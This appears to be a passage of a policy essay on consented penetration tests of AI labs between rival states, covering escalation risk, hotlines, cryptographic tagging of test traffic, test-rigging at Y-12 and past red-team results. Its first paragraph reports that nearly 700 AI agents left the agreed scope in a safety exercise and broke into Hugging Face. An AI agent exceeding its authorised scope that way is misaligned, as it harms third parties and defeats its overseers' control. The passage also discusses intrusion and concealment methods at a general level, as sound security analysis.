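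An attack can also spread to systems outside the lab. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. The specimen rules ban programs that spread by themselves, but testers can still reach an outside company through a shared login system. AI agents can also leave the agreed scope. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents did so during a safety exercise and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A company in a third country would see only a foreign intelligence service on its network, and its government might retaliate without knowing about the agreement.

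The risk of mistaking a test for a real attack is greater when the two states are already quarrelling, because officials who expect an attack are quicker to believe one is happening. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow took it. Starting a test in a calm week doesn't solve the problem, because relations can worsen within 12 weeks. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A test under way that week would have continued through the dispute.

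### Buchanan's argument, and how far consent answers it

Ben Buchanan, a political scientist, explains in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* why states tend to assume the worst about an intruder. He builds on an older idea, the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. His version for computer networks has four steps:

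1. A serious cyberattack takes long preparation, so a state that wants the option of attacking later has to break into the target's networks well in advance.
2. States also break into foreign networks to defend themselves. Buchanan's example is the US National Security Agency's response to a series of Chinese intrusions that it called Byzantine Candor. The agency broke into the hackers' own machines and used what it learned to protect American networks.
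3. The victim of an intrusion can't reliably tell which purpose it serves. The intruder uses much the same methods for both, and can turn access for gathering information into access for an attack.
4. The victim therefore prepares for the worst, often by breaking into the other state's networks, where its own intrusion looks just as threatening.

In the older theory, the security dilemma is less severe when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, reassures other states because it can't be used to invade them. Buchanan argues that this kind of reassurance works poorly for intrusions, because they have no obvious equivalent of a fortress.

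Consent supplies part of the missing information, since the host knows beforehand which lab the verifying state will break into and the official reason for it. But this reassures only the people who know about the agreement, and that group is deliberately kept small. Consent also leaves the third step of the argument largely intact, because a tester with an administrator's account can look for the decoy and hide a backdoor in the same afternoon, and the host can't tell from the permission whether he did both. And if the host finds the same state's spies at a different lab a month later, the agreement doesn't explain why they are there.

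Consent could make matters slightly worse, because a state whose spies are caught in a real theft could claim that they were testers who had strayed out of scope. The host's lawyers would have an answer to that claim, but its ministers would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Buchanan's critics think he overstates the risk of escalation. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, argue that cyberattacks are poor tools for escalation because they are hard to time, uncertain in effect and usually limited in the damage they do. States have also spied on one another's networks for decades without going to war over it. A misunderstood test would therefore probably not cause a war by itself. A more plausible result is a round of expulsions and retaliatory hacking that ends with the collapse of the AI agreement the test was meant to support.

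### Warning the defenders or testing them

The simplest way to prevent a misunderstanding is to tell everybody. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion at the Nevada test site on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at the Semipalatinsk test site, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The two countries wanted to settle how to check compliance with a treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. They agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

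The experiment is the best precedent for letting a rival's specialists into a very secret place. It was also reciprocal, so each side had visitors of its own to protect while it was host, which would be a sensible arrangement for labs too. Both governments had announced the measurement, so nobody could mistake it for an attack, and the announcement had no effect on the size of the explosion. Announcing a penetration test could spoil the result, because a lab's ability to notice a thief depends a great deal on whether its defenders know that one is coming.

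A test can also cause a false alarm if the people who would respond to an attack don't know about it. In August 2018, the security firm Lookout found a fake copy of the login page for the US Democratic Party's voter database. It told the Democratic National Committee (DNC), whose emails Russian hackers had stolen two years earlier. The DNC called the FBI, and by 22 August the press had reported an attempted hack. By early the next day, the DNC had concluded that the page was a test. The party's Michigan branch had arranged it without asking the DNC.

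The defenders spotted the page quickly and reported it to the right people. The alarm went public only because nobody who handled the report before it reached the newspapers knew about the test. The result was merely embarrassing because everyone involved was on the same side and the DNC could believe its colleagues in Michigan. In a test between rivals, the explanation would come from the party suspected of the attack, and the other side would have less reason to believe it.

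One compromise is to warn defenders only that a test will take place at some time during the year, but this could make them careless. Suppose the testers attack for 12 weeks of the year and set off an alarm in one in five of those weeks, while a real operation by the same state, or a good imitation of one, sets off an alarm in one week out of 200. In an average week, the chance of an alarm is then about 0.046 from the test and 0.005 from a real operation, so an alarm that points to that state has about a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the test. These rates are invented, but the problem would remain with many others. A defender who knew a test was due that year could reasonably guess that an intruder was a tester, which would help a real thief.

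The defenders should treat every alarm as real. They can lock accounts, disconnect machines and search the network without asking anybody, because a thief would face the same response and the verifying state wants to see it. But nothing more is learned about the lab's security if the host's government expels a diplomat or attacks a foreign server. Such actions should require approval from an official who knows about the test. Only the few people who can authorise action outside the lab need to be warned, which makes the test very little less realistic.

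Telling government agencies about the test but not the lab's defenders works less well where those agencies help guard the lab, because their analysts are then defenders too and shouldn't know about it. If an agency's rules allow retaliation automatically or on a junior officer's decision, it would need to change them before the test, and it might refuse.

### A staffed line between the two governments

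When the host's official learns that the defenders have caught somebody, he needs to reach a counterpart who can say whether the intruder is a tester. Each government should have an officer on duty around the clock for as long as a test might happen. The two officers should speak every day, whether or not a test is in progress, so that nobody who learns about a call can infer from it that there is a test.

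The United States and China have promised each other something similar, agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which nearly match, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Their 2024 talks on AI risk in Switzerland had gone badly. Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

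Progress is easier to see on the military side than in the AI channel. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Two weeks later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

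*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. There seems to be no public account of that meeting, if it took place. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear.

Even a working channel might not cover a permitted attack. The experts VOA interviewed expect it to deal with other kinds of incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A permitted test is deliberate but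 not hostile, does no serious harm if it goes well, and may not use AI at all. The two governments would have to add a category for it or set up a separate line.

The channel could still provide useful staff and practice. Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical people, who could also check evidence about a test. He adds that such a channel could stay useful in tense periods, though whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before an emergency in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, and daily calls about lab tests would be one way to get it.

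A hotline also has limits that better staffing can't remove. One side may refuse to talk, as Beijing did when the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The listener may also not believe the caller. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Washington would need some evidence to support an assurance that the hackers in a Beijing lab were only testers.

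### Proving which traffic belongs to the test

The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised the same difficulty about accidents. In an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he imagines AI agents from one country getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. For a planned test, the verifying state can prepare proof beforehand that the attack is not a real one.

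The method uses fingerprints like those of the daily logs, this time made from secret keys. Cryptographers call such a fingerprint a commitment, because its owner can't swap the secret for another one later. For a 12-week test, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Before the test, the testers generate 84 long random keys, one for each day. They give the control group a fingerprint of each key.
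2. During the test, the testers' tools attach a short tag to the traffic they send. The tool calculates the tag from the day's key, the time, the sending and receiving machines and the contents of the message. Without the key, the tag looks like random data.
3. If an alarm goes beyond the lab, the control group asks for that day's key. It checks the key against the fingerprint and then recalculates the tags on the traffic that the defenders recorded.
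4. If the tags match, somebody who held the testers' key sent the traffic. The testers switch to a new key at once, because anybody who has the old one could now forge tags.

A forger who guesses a 64-bit tag at random has about one chance in 18 quintillion (2^64) of matching a given message. Copying an old tag onto new traffic won't work either, because the time, machines and contents would differ. The verifying state hands over the fingerprints before the test, so it can't later excuse a real theft by claiming it was part of the permitted test.

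Some of the testers' actions can't carry a tag. If a tester logs in with an employee's password through the lab's ordinary login page, the traffic will probably look like the employee's. The daily log fingerprints in the specimen rules come too late to help with an alarm at noon. The testers could instead send the control group a sealed note shortly before each such action, giving the account and the time. The notes should arrive at regular intervals, with blank ones in between, so that their timing doesn't show when the testers are busy.

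If the host asked for keys every day, its members of the control group could follow the whole attack and might warn the defenders. The host's right to ask should therefore apply only when someone proposes action outside the lab, and the final report should list each request. Someone who stole the keys could tag their own attack, and the control group would vouch for it. To prevent this, the testers should keep the keys on a separate device that produces tags but releases the keys only with approval from two people.

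A matching tag shows that traffic came from the testers, but not that they followed the rules. Untagged traffic may come from a criminal, a third state, a faulty tool or a second team that the verifying state sent without telling anyone. The safest rule is for the host to treat all untagged activity as hostile, and the verifying state should accept this in advance.

### The stop order and the search afterwards

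Either government would have the right to halt the test through the duty officers, which would also help defenders tell whether suspicious activity is part of it. If the activity ends when the stop order goes out, it was probably part of the test. If it continues, either there is a real intruder or the testers are disobeying the order.

This only works if the testers' programs receive the order quickly. Hidden programs often contact their controller once a day or less, because frequent contact is easier to notice. Requiring contact every hour would let the order take effect within an hour, but it would also make the testers somewhat easier to catch. A program that has lost its connection should shut down by itself. The shutdown should leave the program and its records in place, because a host that saw evidence disappear during an investigation would take it as a sign of guilt.

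After the test, the lab rebuilds the machines the testers entered. The two sides also need to look for leftover access that a rebuild misses, such as through the firmware in network equipment or new keys to the lab's cloud accounts.

U.S. Cyber Command's missions on partners' networks are a working model of a joint search, because the host's staff can see what the visitors do and remove. One team worked in Ukraine from December 2021 until shortly before Russia's invasion in February 2022, so such missions can go ahead even when tensions are high. But the local defenders knew the Americans were there, and both governments wanted to find somebody else's intruders. Testers searching a rival's lab would be looking for their own programs and would have a reason to overlook one.

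The host's engineers should therefore search for any remaining access themselves, while the testers answer questions from another room. This also stops the testers from using the search to learn more about the network. When the search ends, both governments can sign a list of the access they have removed and agree what happens if the lab finds something else later. They might allow three days for a private explanation before either makes a public accusation. The list would settle arguments about access known to both sides, but an honest verifying state would remain under some suspicion as long as the lab kept its old equipment.

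### One alert, hour by hour

Suppose Alder Labs is in the ninth week of its test. The testers have just received an administrator's account, as the specimen rules provide, and the two governments are arguing about chip exports. At two in the morning, the testers start copying a decoy model that the defenders believe is real. A third state's spies are also on one machine in Alder's network, and nobody knows about them yet.

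The table shows two timelines for this alert, with invented times. In the version without remedies, the two governments have agreed to the test, but only two officials on each side know about it, and the host's two are off duty. In the version with remedies, the control group, duty line, tags and stop order are all in place.

| Hours after the first alert | Without the remedies | With the remedies |
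|---|---|---|
| 0 | An Alder analyst sees an administrator's account copying model files | The same |
| 1 | The defenders lock the account, block large transfers and find unfamiliar programs on 12 machines, which they leave running to watch them | The same |
| 3 | The national cyber agency recognises the verifying state's tools and wakes the security minister | The agency recognises the tools; its director, who is in the control group, holds back any action outside Alder and calls the duty line |
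| 4 | The minister approves a counterattack on the server that was receiving the files, which is in a third country | The two duty officers order the test to stop |
| 5 | The agency disables the server, and a hospital that shares it loses its booking system | The programs on 11 machines fall silent; the one on the twelfth keeps sending |
| 6 | The foreign minister summons the verifying state's ambassador, who knows nothing about a test and denies everything | The testers release the day's key; the tags match the traffic from the same 11 machines |
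| 8 | A newspaper reports the theft | The control group tells Alder to treat the twelfth machine as a real break-in |
| 16 | One of the two officials lands after a long flight, hears the news and explains the test | Alder finds out how the third state's spies got in and begins to remove them |
| 24 | The verifying state hands over its logs, which cover only 11 machines, and the agency concludes that it is hiding the twelfth | Alder finishes the removal and checks its other systems |
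| 48 | The host withdraws its consent, and the third country demands an explanation for the hospital | The two governments agree to resume, with defenders who now know about the test |

The versions are identical for the first two hours, so the remedies haven't made the defenders' task easier, and the final report can fairly record that Alder caught the testers in week nine. The versions differ from hour three, when the agency's findings reach an official who knows about the test and can hold back a response. If the two governments could adopt only one remedy, it should be having such an official in place.

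He can only help if he hears about the intrusion before the public does. If an Alder employee had told a journalist at hour two, the host's government would have faced questions it could not yet answer, and confirming the test would have ended its secrecy. The two governments should agree in advance on a short holding statement, for example that they are investigating an incident and are in contact with each other.

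The twelfth machine would remain a problem even in the better version, because the tags and the stop order show only that the program on it wasn't part of the declared test, not that it belonged to a third state. If Alder's investigation hadn't found where the intruders came from, some people in the host's government would suspect that the verifying state had sent a second team under cover of the first.

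## Whether either side would test and report honestly

It would be reasonable to suspect that the verifying state had sent a second team into Alder Labs, because both governments have reasons to cheat. The verifying state wants to know whether a third party could steal the lab's models, but it might also want to steal them itself, and its best hacking tools become less useful once a rival has seen them. The host needs the lab to look secure so that the other side keeps its part of the agreement. It can find out how secure the lab really is by sending in its own testers and keeping the results secret.

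The table shows the test as a game in which each side ranks four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The verifying state's rank comes first. The ranks are a guess at how two rivals that distrust each other would rank the outcomes.

| | Host leaves the lab as it normally is | Host prepares the lab for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying state uses its best tools and reports truthfully | 3, 3: both learn about real weaknesses, and the lab repairs them | 1, 4: the verifying state reveals its tools and learns little; the lab looks secure |
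| Verifying state holds back tools or hides findings | 4, 1: the verifying state keeps a way in; the host gets false reassurance | 2, 2: both keep their secrets, and the test shows very little |

With these ranks, the test is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does, but both would prefer an honest test to one in which both cheat.

These rankings could easily be different. A verifying state that fears theft by criminals more than it values its own access to the lab would rank the honest test first. If the host also ranked it first, each side would do best to be honest as long as the other was, and would only need to be fairly confident of the other's honesty. Agencies within one government may also disagree. The officials who negotiated the agreement probably want the truth, while the intelligence service that supplies the testers wants to protect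 its tools.

### Holding back the best tools

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model when a state should use a hacking tool that it may lose by using. The tool can be one zero-day, several, or something non-technical such as an insider. The model has four main quantities:

- Stealth (S) is the chance that the tool will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it.
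- The stakes (s) are what the owner would gain by using it now. The owner knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely each level is in future.
- The discount rate (w) is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today, typically about 0.9.

The owner chooses a threshold T and uses the tool whenever the stakes reach it. If G(T) is the average gain on those occasions, the value of the tool is

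V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

An owner who sets a low threshold for using the tool can use it often, but gains less each time and risks losing it before an important occasion. High persistence is a reason to wait, and high stealth is a reason to use the tool sooner.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set each year by the roll of a six-sided die. With persistence of 0.8, stealth of 0.4 and a discount rate of 0.9, the best threshold is 3. The stakes are at least 3 in four years out of six and average 4.5 in those years, so the value of the tool is 3 / 0.52, or about 5.77.

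Suppose the owner is a verifying state deciding whether to use this tool in a lab test. Stealth depends partly on how alert the target is, and it would be low in a test because the defenders review the attack afterwards and the rules require the testers to report their route. If stealth in a test is only 0.1, using the tool gives the state the value of the test plus 0.52 in expected future value (0.9 × 0.1 × 5.77). Saving the tool gives it 4.15 (0.9 × 0.8 × 5.77). The state should therefore use the tool only if the test is worth more than 3.63.

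For a secret theft with stealth of 0.4, the same calculation gives 2.08. A state that valued the test and the theft equally, at 3, would hold the tool back during the test and use it to steal.

The inputs are invented, but a test will nearly always expose a tool more than a secret operation does. Axelrod and Iliev also note that rare, important events matter far more in international affairs than typical ones. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the test has to be worth about 12.8, which is higher than four of the six stakes.

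One of Axelrod and Iliev's four cases resembles a test because it revealed a weakness that the other side could repair. In September 2010, during a dispute over a detained trawler captain, China stopped exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited until the stakes were higher. They were probably too pessimistic about how much leverage would survive, since China used rare-earth controls against the United States in 2025. But a lab that has watched a break-in can repair its network much faster than a country can open mines.

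States may become less protective of their tools if others keep finding the flaws those tools exploit. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on hundreds of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, of which others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent in three years. That suggests persistence close to 1. AI has since sped up discovery, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that the change in pace is measurable. Monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview allegedly found thousands of zero-days in testing.

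If persistence in the example falls to 0.4 and ordinary stealth to 0.2, the value of the tool drops to 4.27 and the test only has to be worth more than 1.15. The state would then use the tool in most tests, because it would probably lose the tool soon anyway. But nobody outside the agencies knows how many of the newly disclosed flaws were in a government's stock. The most obscure flaws, which a state would most want to save for a theft, may last much longer than the average.

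### Hiding a success or inventing one

Testers who get in can report that they failed. The verifying state's spies could then use the same route later, and the host would have less reason to look for them. But the route would also stay open to criminals and other states, so the verifying state is most tempted to hide a successful break-in when it thinks nobody else could find the route.

Testers who hide a complete theft risk being caught, because the lab's records may show a decoy leaving the network. They can hide a partial success much more easily. Suppose a tester opens a file, sees an administrator's password and never uses it. The log records only that he opened the file. His team can truthfully report everything it did while keeping the password, its most useful finding, secret.

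A verifying state might invent a success if it wanted an excuse to abandon its own limits on AI or to demand more intrusive inspections. It could also break the rules by bribing an engineer for a copy of the decoy, then claim it obtained the copy through an intrusion. The host might be tempted to deny that a captured file is the decoy.

### How the host could distort the test, and what happened at Y-12

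The host can distort the result without making a false statement. It can repair the tested system and assign its best analysts to it while neglecting its other systems. It can store the decoy somewhere better protected than the real weights. A member of the control group can informally warn the lab's head of security about the test.

The host can also use the test to study how its rival attacks. This doesn't break the rules, because recording an intruder's tools is part of a defender's job. In 2019, the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency about a year before those tools leaked. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an American attack.

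The best evidence that tested parties prepare comes from a test of the guards at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003, the guards defended the site in four simulated attack scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site manager was suspicious and called in the inspector general of the US Department of Energy, which owns the site.

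Two guards had watched simulations of all four attack scenarios the day before the test, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Both denied that this had affected what they did or told others. But the simulations showed which early events would identify each scenario, and the inspector general judged the results tainted and unreliable. After the first scenario, word of the order of the remaining attacks also spread among the lower ranks.

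The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s:

- Managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, what they were after and whether they would use a diversion.
- A guard followed the mock attackers while they toured the site to prepare.
- Guards parked trucks where they could later use them as barricades.
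- Managers replaced less prepared guards with better ones, or kept six or seven extra armed guards on stand-by.
- Guards disabled the laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots by removing the batteries, putting them in backwards, or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

Guards reportedly learned the target and the exact number of attackers about three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001. The inspector general found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Two employees whom witnesses accused of involvement denied passing on secret information. The evidence for the 2003 leak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for two decades of cheating.

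The guards' employer, a contractor called Wackenhut, also helped to plan the tests, and part of its fee depended on its performance. A host state would be in a similar position, with far more at stake than a fee. It would negotiate the test, supply half of the control group and benefit if the attack failed.

Y-12 had trouble again in 2012, when a security test leaked to its guards. After a break-in that July, the Department began an inspection that included tests of the guards' knowledge and skills. According to the same office's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the site's main contractor forwarded the test to a manager at the guard company, and it reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a training aid. The guards denied any intent to cheat, which the inspectors found questionable but couldn't disprove. Even when everyone works for the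 same government, it can be hard to prove whether a leak was deliberate.

The suspicion in 2003 arose only because someone had made a prediction before the test. Two states could likewise have the lab's usual testers give the control group a sealed estimate of how far the attack will get. A much better defence than estimated would then lead to an investigation, although a dishonest host could arrange for the estimate to predict a strong defence.

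### Deciding which flaws to disclose

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), set out in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. A board of agencies with offensive, defensive and commercial interests then weighs, among other things, how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for intelligence. The policy favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

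The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had first considered in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The agencies don't record how many of these the makers repaired. The number of flaws submitted for review goes to Congress only in a classified report, so the public can't work out what share the government kept secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the process has exceptions, so some flaws never reach the board.

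A duty to disclose everything the testers found or used would conflict with this process. The board weighs each flaw separately, while the treaty would commit the testing state in advance to disclosing all of them. The specimen rules for Alder give the testers 24 hours to report a critical route, which is too short to settle a dispute between agencies. The testing state may also have learned of some flaws from allies who haven't agreed to share them with a rival.

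The agencies could avoid the conflict by reviewing every tool before the test and giving the testers only the ones whose flaws they were willing to disclose. But they would mostly approve tools whose flaws they no longer valued. Holding back would then be official policy, and the testers could truthfully say they had used every tool they were allowed to use.

Telling only the lab about a product flaw would be worse than telling the maker or keeping quiet, because the rival could use the unrepaired flaw against the verifying state's own networks. Telling the maker is safer, but publishing the flaw along with a repair starts a race between attackers and users installing the repair. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers exploited a flaw in remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which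 about 30 per cent of disclosed flaws still had no repair after a month.

American policy on these flaws may change. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the VEP must change because AI is finding so many flaws. According to Mayer Brown (2026), an executive order of June 2026 also created a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs and gave the NSA's director a formal role. The clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, checks reported flaws and passes them to software makers, and companies take part voluntarily (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). American testers could send product flaws through it without telling the maker which lab they had attacked.

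Weaknesses specific to the lab are much easier to disclose than product flaws. A forgotten copy of the weights or an account with too many privileges is of no use against anyone else, so the verifying state loses only its way into that lab by reporting it. A treaty could require the testers to report such weaknesses within 24 hours and send product flaws to the maker under a slower procedure.

### Remedies against cheating

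If the control group has fingerprints of the decoys before the test, the testers can't invent a success, because they have to produce a file that matches, and the host can't deny a real one. But if the decoy is a model with published weights, anyone can download it and produce a match. The lab should therefore make small random changes throughout the decoy to make the file unique without spoiling the model. It could divide the file into 1,000 pieces and fingerprint each one. For Alder, where success means taking a tenth of a decoy, the testers would have to produce 100 matching pieces. If the lab changed each decoy differently, the matches would also show which decoy the testers had reached.

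A file with a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the testers obtained it by permitted means, so they should have to repeat their steps in front of the control group. Fingerprints also can't show whether the testers hid a success or held back tools, or whether the lab prepared for the test.

Choosing the system and the date at random makes it harder for the host to prepare. Suppose the host lists 20 systems and prepares five. One random choice has a 25 per cent chance of landing on a prepared system, and two different choices have only about a 5 per cent chance of both doing so (5/20 × 4/19). To keep either side from controlling the choice, each can pick a secret number and give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. After exchanging fingerprints, they reveal the numbers, add them and divide by 20. The remainder determines which system is tested. The result is random as long as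 at least one side chose its number at random.

This leaves the host free to omit its worst systems from the list, and the officials who have to know the result could leak it. It also has no effect on dishonest testers. Wackenhut added a useful step after learning that managers had used stand-by guards. It recorded where the guards were at a given moment and started the exercise with them in those positions. A lab could likewise record its security settings and staff rota every week and give the control group fingerprints of the records. After the test, the verifying state could compare the records from the weeks before and during the attack. This would reveal sudden reinforcements, but not a quiet warning to the people already on duty.

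A neutral team has less reason to hide a success or invent one, and no spying operation of its own to protect. It is also less likely to hold back its best tools, but mainly because it won't have a leading state's secret ones. In a joint team, the host's members can see most of what the visitors find, which makes hiding a success much harder but gives the visitors another reason to hold back their best tools. Neither arrangement stops the host from preparing the lab for the test. After the 2003 test at Y-12, the inspector general asked managers to evaluate whether the same contractor should both plan such tests and defend the site in them. Two rival states should keep those jobs separate, whichever team carries out the attack.

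Reciprocal tests give each side something to lose in later rounds. If the ranks in the table are treated as amounts, cheating an honest partner once gains one point (4 instead of 3). If the partner finds out and both cheat from then on, the cheater loses one point in every later round. These losses total nine points if each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so honesty is the better choice when the chance of getting caught is above one in nine. If the agreement is fragile and each round counts for only 60 per cent as much, the losses total just 1.5 points and the chance has to be above two in three.

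A lab that stages a test leaves witnesses and records, so the chance of discovery may well be high enough to deter this. But the other side has almost no way to discover that a verifying state held back its best zero-day. Reciprocity also works badly when one country has many more leading labs than the other. A false accusation could end honest testing as easily as a true one.

If the treaty requires testers to disclose their successful break-ins, hiding one is a clear breach. To check compliance, the host could plant a few weaknesses and see whether the testers report them. Testers who suspected this would report everything that looked planted and keep the rest secret. The duty to disclose also gives the host some protection against its rival later using a route that the testers found but didn't report, because catching a spy on that route would be evidence of the breach.

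But disclosure gives a state more reason to hold tools back, because it lowers the stealth of every tool the testers use. If it cuts stealth in the earlier example from 0.1 to zero, the test has to be worth 4.15 instead of 3.63 to justify using the tool. A duty to disclose only weaknesses specific to the lab would avoid much of this effect and still cover many of the routes a thief might take. None of the five remedies forces a state to use a tool it wants to keep. The verifying state knows what it held back and can allow for that, but the host may believe that its lab withstood the best attack its rival could make.

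## What earlier testing programmes found and what they missed

A host can compare its lab with the organisations that official testers have attacked over the past thirty years. None of those testers came from a rival state, and few had resources close to those of a leading intelligence service, but they usually got into the computer networks they attacked.

### How testers usually get in

In June 1997, the US military held an unannounced exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. A team from the National Security Agency played hackers working for a hostile state. Published accounts put its size at 25 to 35 people, and its members could use only publicly available equipment and software. Within a few days they had broken into computers at Pacific Command in Hawaii and at the Pentagon, where they forged emails and disrupted communications. The exercise also included attacks on power grids and emergency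 telephone lines, but these were only simulated, so they are not evidence of how well those systems would have withstood a real attack. In February 1998, two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice broke into military computers. The Pentagon set up its first joint task force for defending its networks that December.

Two decades later, the Pentagon's testers were having similar success against new weapons. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. It found that nearly all the major weapon programmes that went through operational testing had flaws that could stop the weapon from doing its job. One team of two people got into a system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams found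 commercial software with its default password unchanged and looked the password up on the internet. One team copied 100 gigabytes of data, equal to a tenth of a one-terabyte decoy at Alder Labs.

A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time testers take to break a password is a poor measure of security. An attacker who can spend months on a system hardly cares whether it takes hours or days. But the times do show how little skill the testers needed.

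Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who could physically reach the equipment, such as visitors on a tour. If the testers had attacked only remotely, the system would have looked secure.

Earlier tests had often done little good because the flaws they found were not repaired. In one case, the people responsible for a weapon had repaired only one of the 20 flaws found in a previous test, and the new team used the remaining flaws to take control. Officials said they had worked out a solution but a contractor had failed to carry it out. Another team got in through ten flaws that earlier testers had reported. For a verifying state, these cases are a strong argument for the return visit in Alder's rules.

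CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, publishes detailed accounts of some of its red team's operations. Three accounts published in 2023 and 2024 describe attacks on large organisations.

| Organisation | First way in | How far the testers got | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large operator of critical infrastructure, tested in 2022 | Phishing emails to staff | Several sites, and machines next to the most sensitive systems | Nothing, even when the testers tried to set off alarms |
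| Civilian federal agency, tested in 2023 | A known flaw in an unrepaired web server; phishing | Full control of the agency's Windows network, and from there into a partner organisation | Nothing for about five months |
| Another operator of critical infrastructure, account published in 2024 | A web shell from an earlier security assessment | Full control of the Windows network and access to several sensitive systems | Early signs of the attack, but they acted too slowly |

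The testers in the 2022 test didn't reach their final targets. Requests for a second proof of identity stopped them at one sensitive system, and they ran out of time to carry out their plan for another. But they had moved between several sites without anyone noticing, and a government that heard only that they missed their targets wouldn't know this.

At the federal agency, the testers told a few officials who knew about the test that the server was unpatched soon after they got in. The agency still took more than two weeks to install an available patch, and it didn't examine the server closely enough to detect the testers' intrusion. The testers also entered another organisation's network through its links with the agency. If a foreign team did the same from a lab's network, the host's consent would not cover access to a partner in a third country.

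The web shell in the last case shows that even an honest tester can leave its host open to later intruders. A web shell is a small program that lets someone control a web server remotely, and an outside party had failed to remove this one after checking the organisation's security. CISA's team first tried phishing, but a protective measure it hadn't known about blocked the malicious files. The team then found the web shell and used it to get in.

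### Why defenders miss the testers

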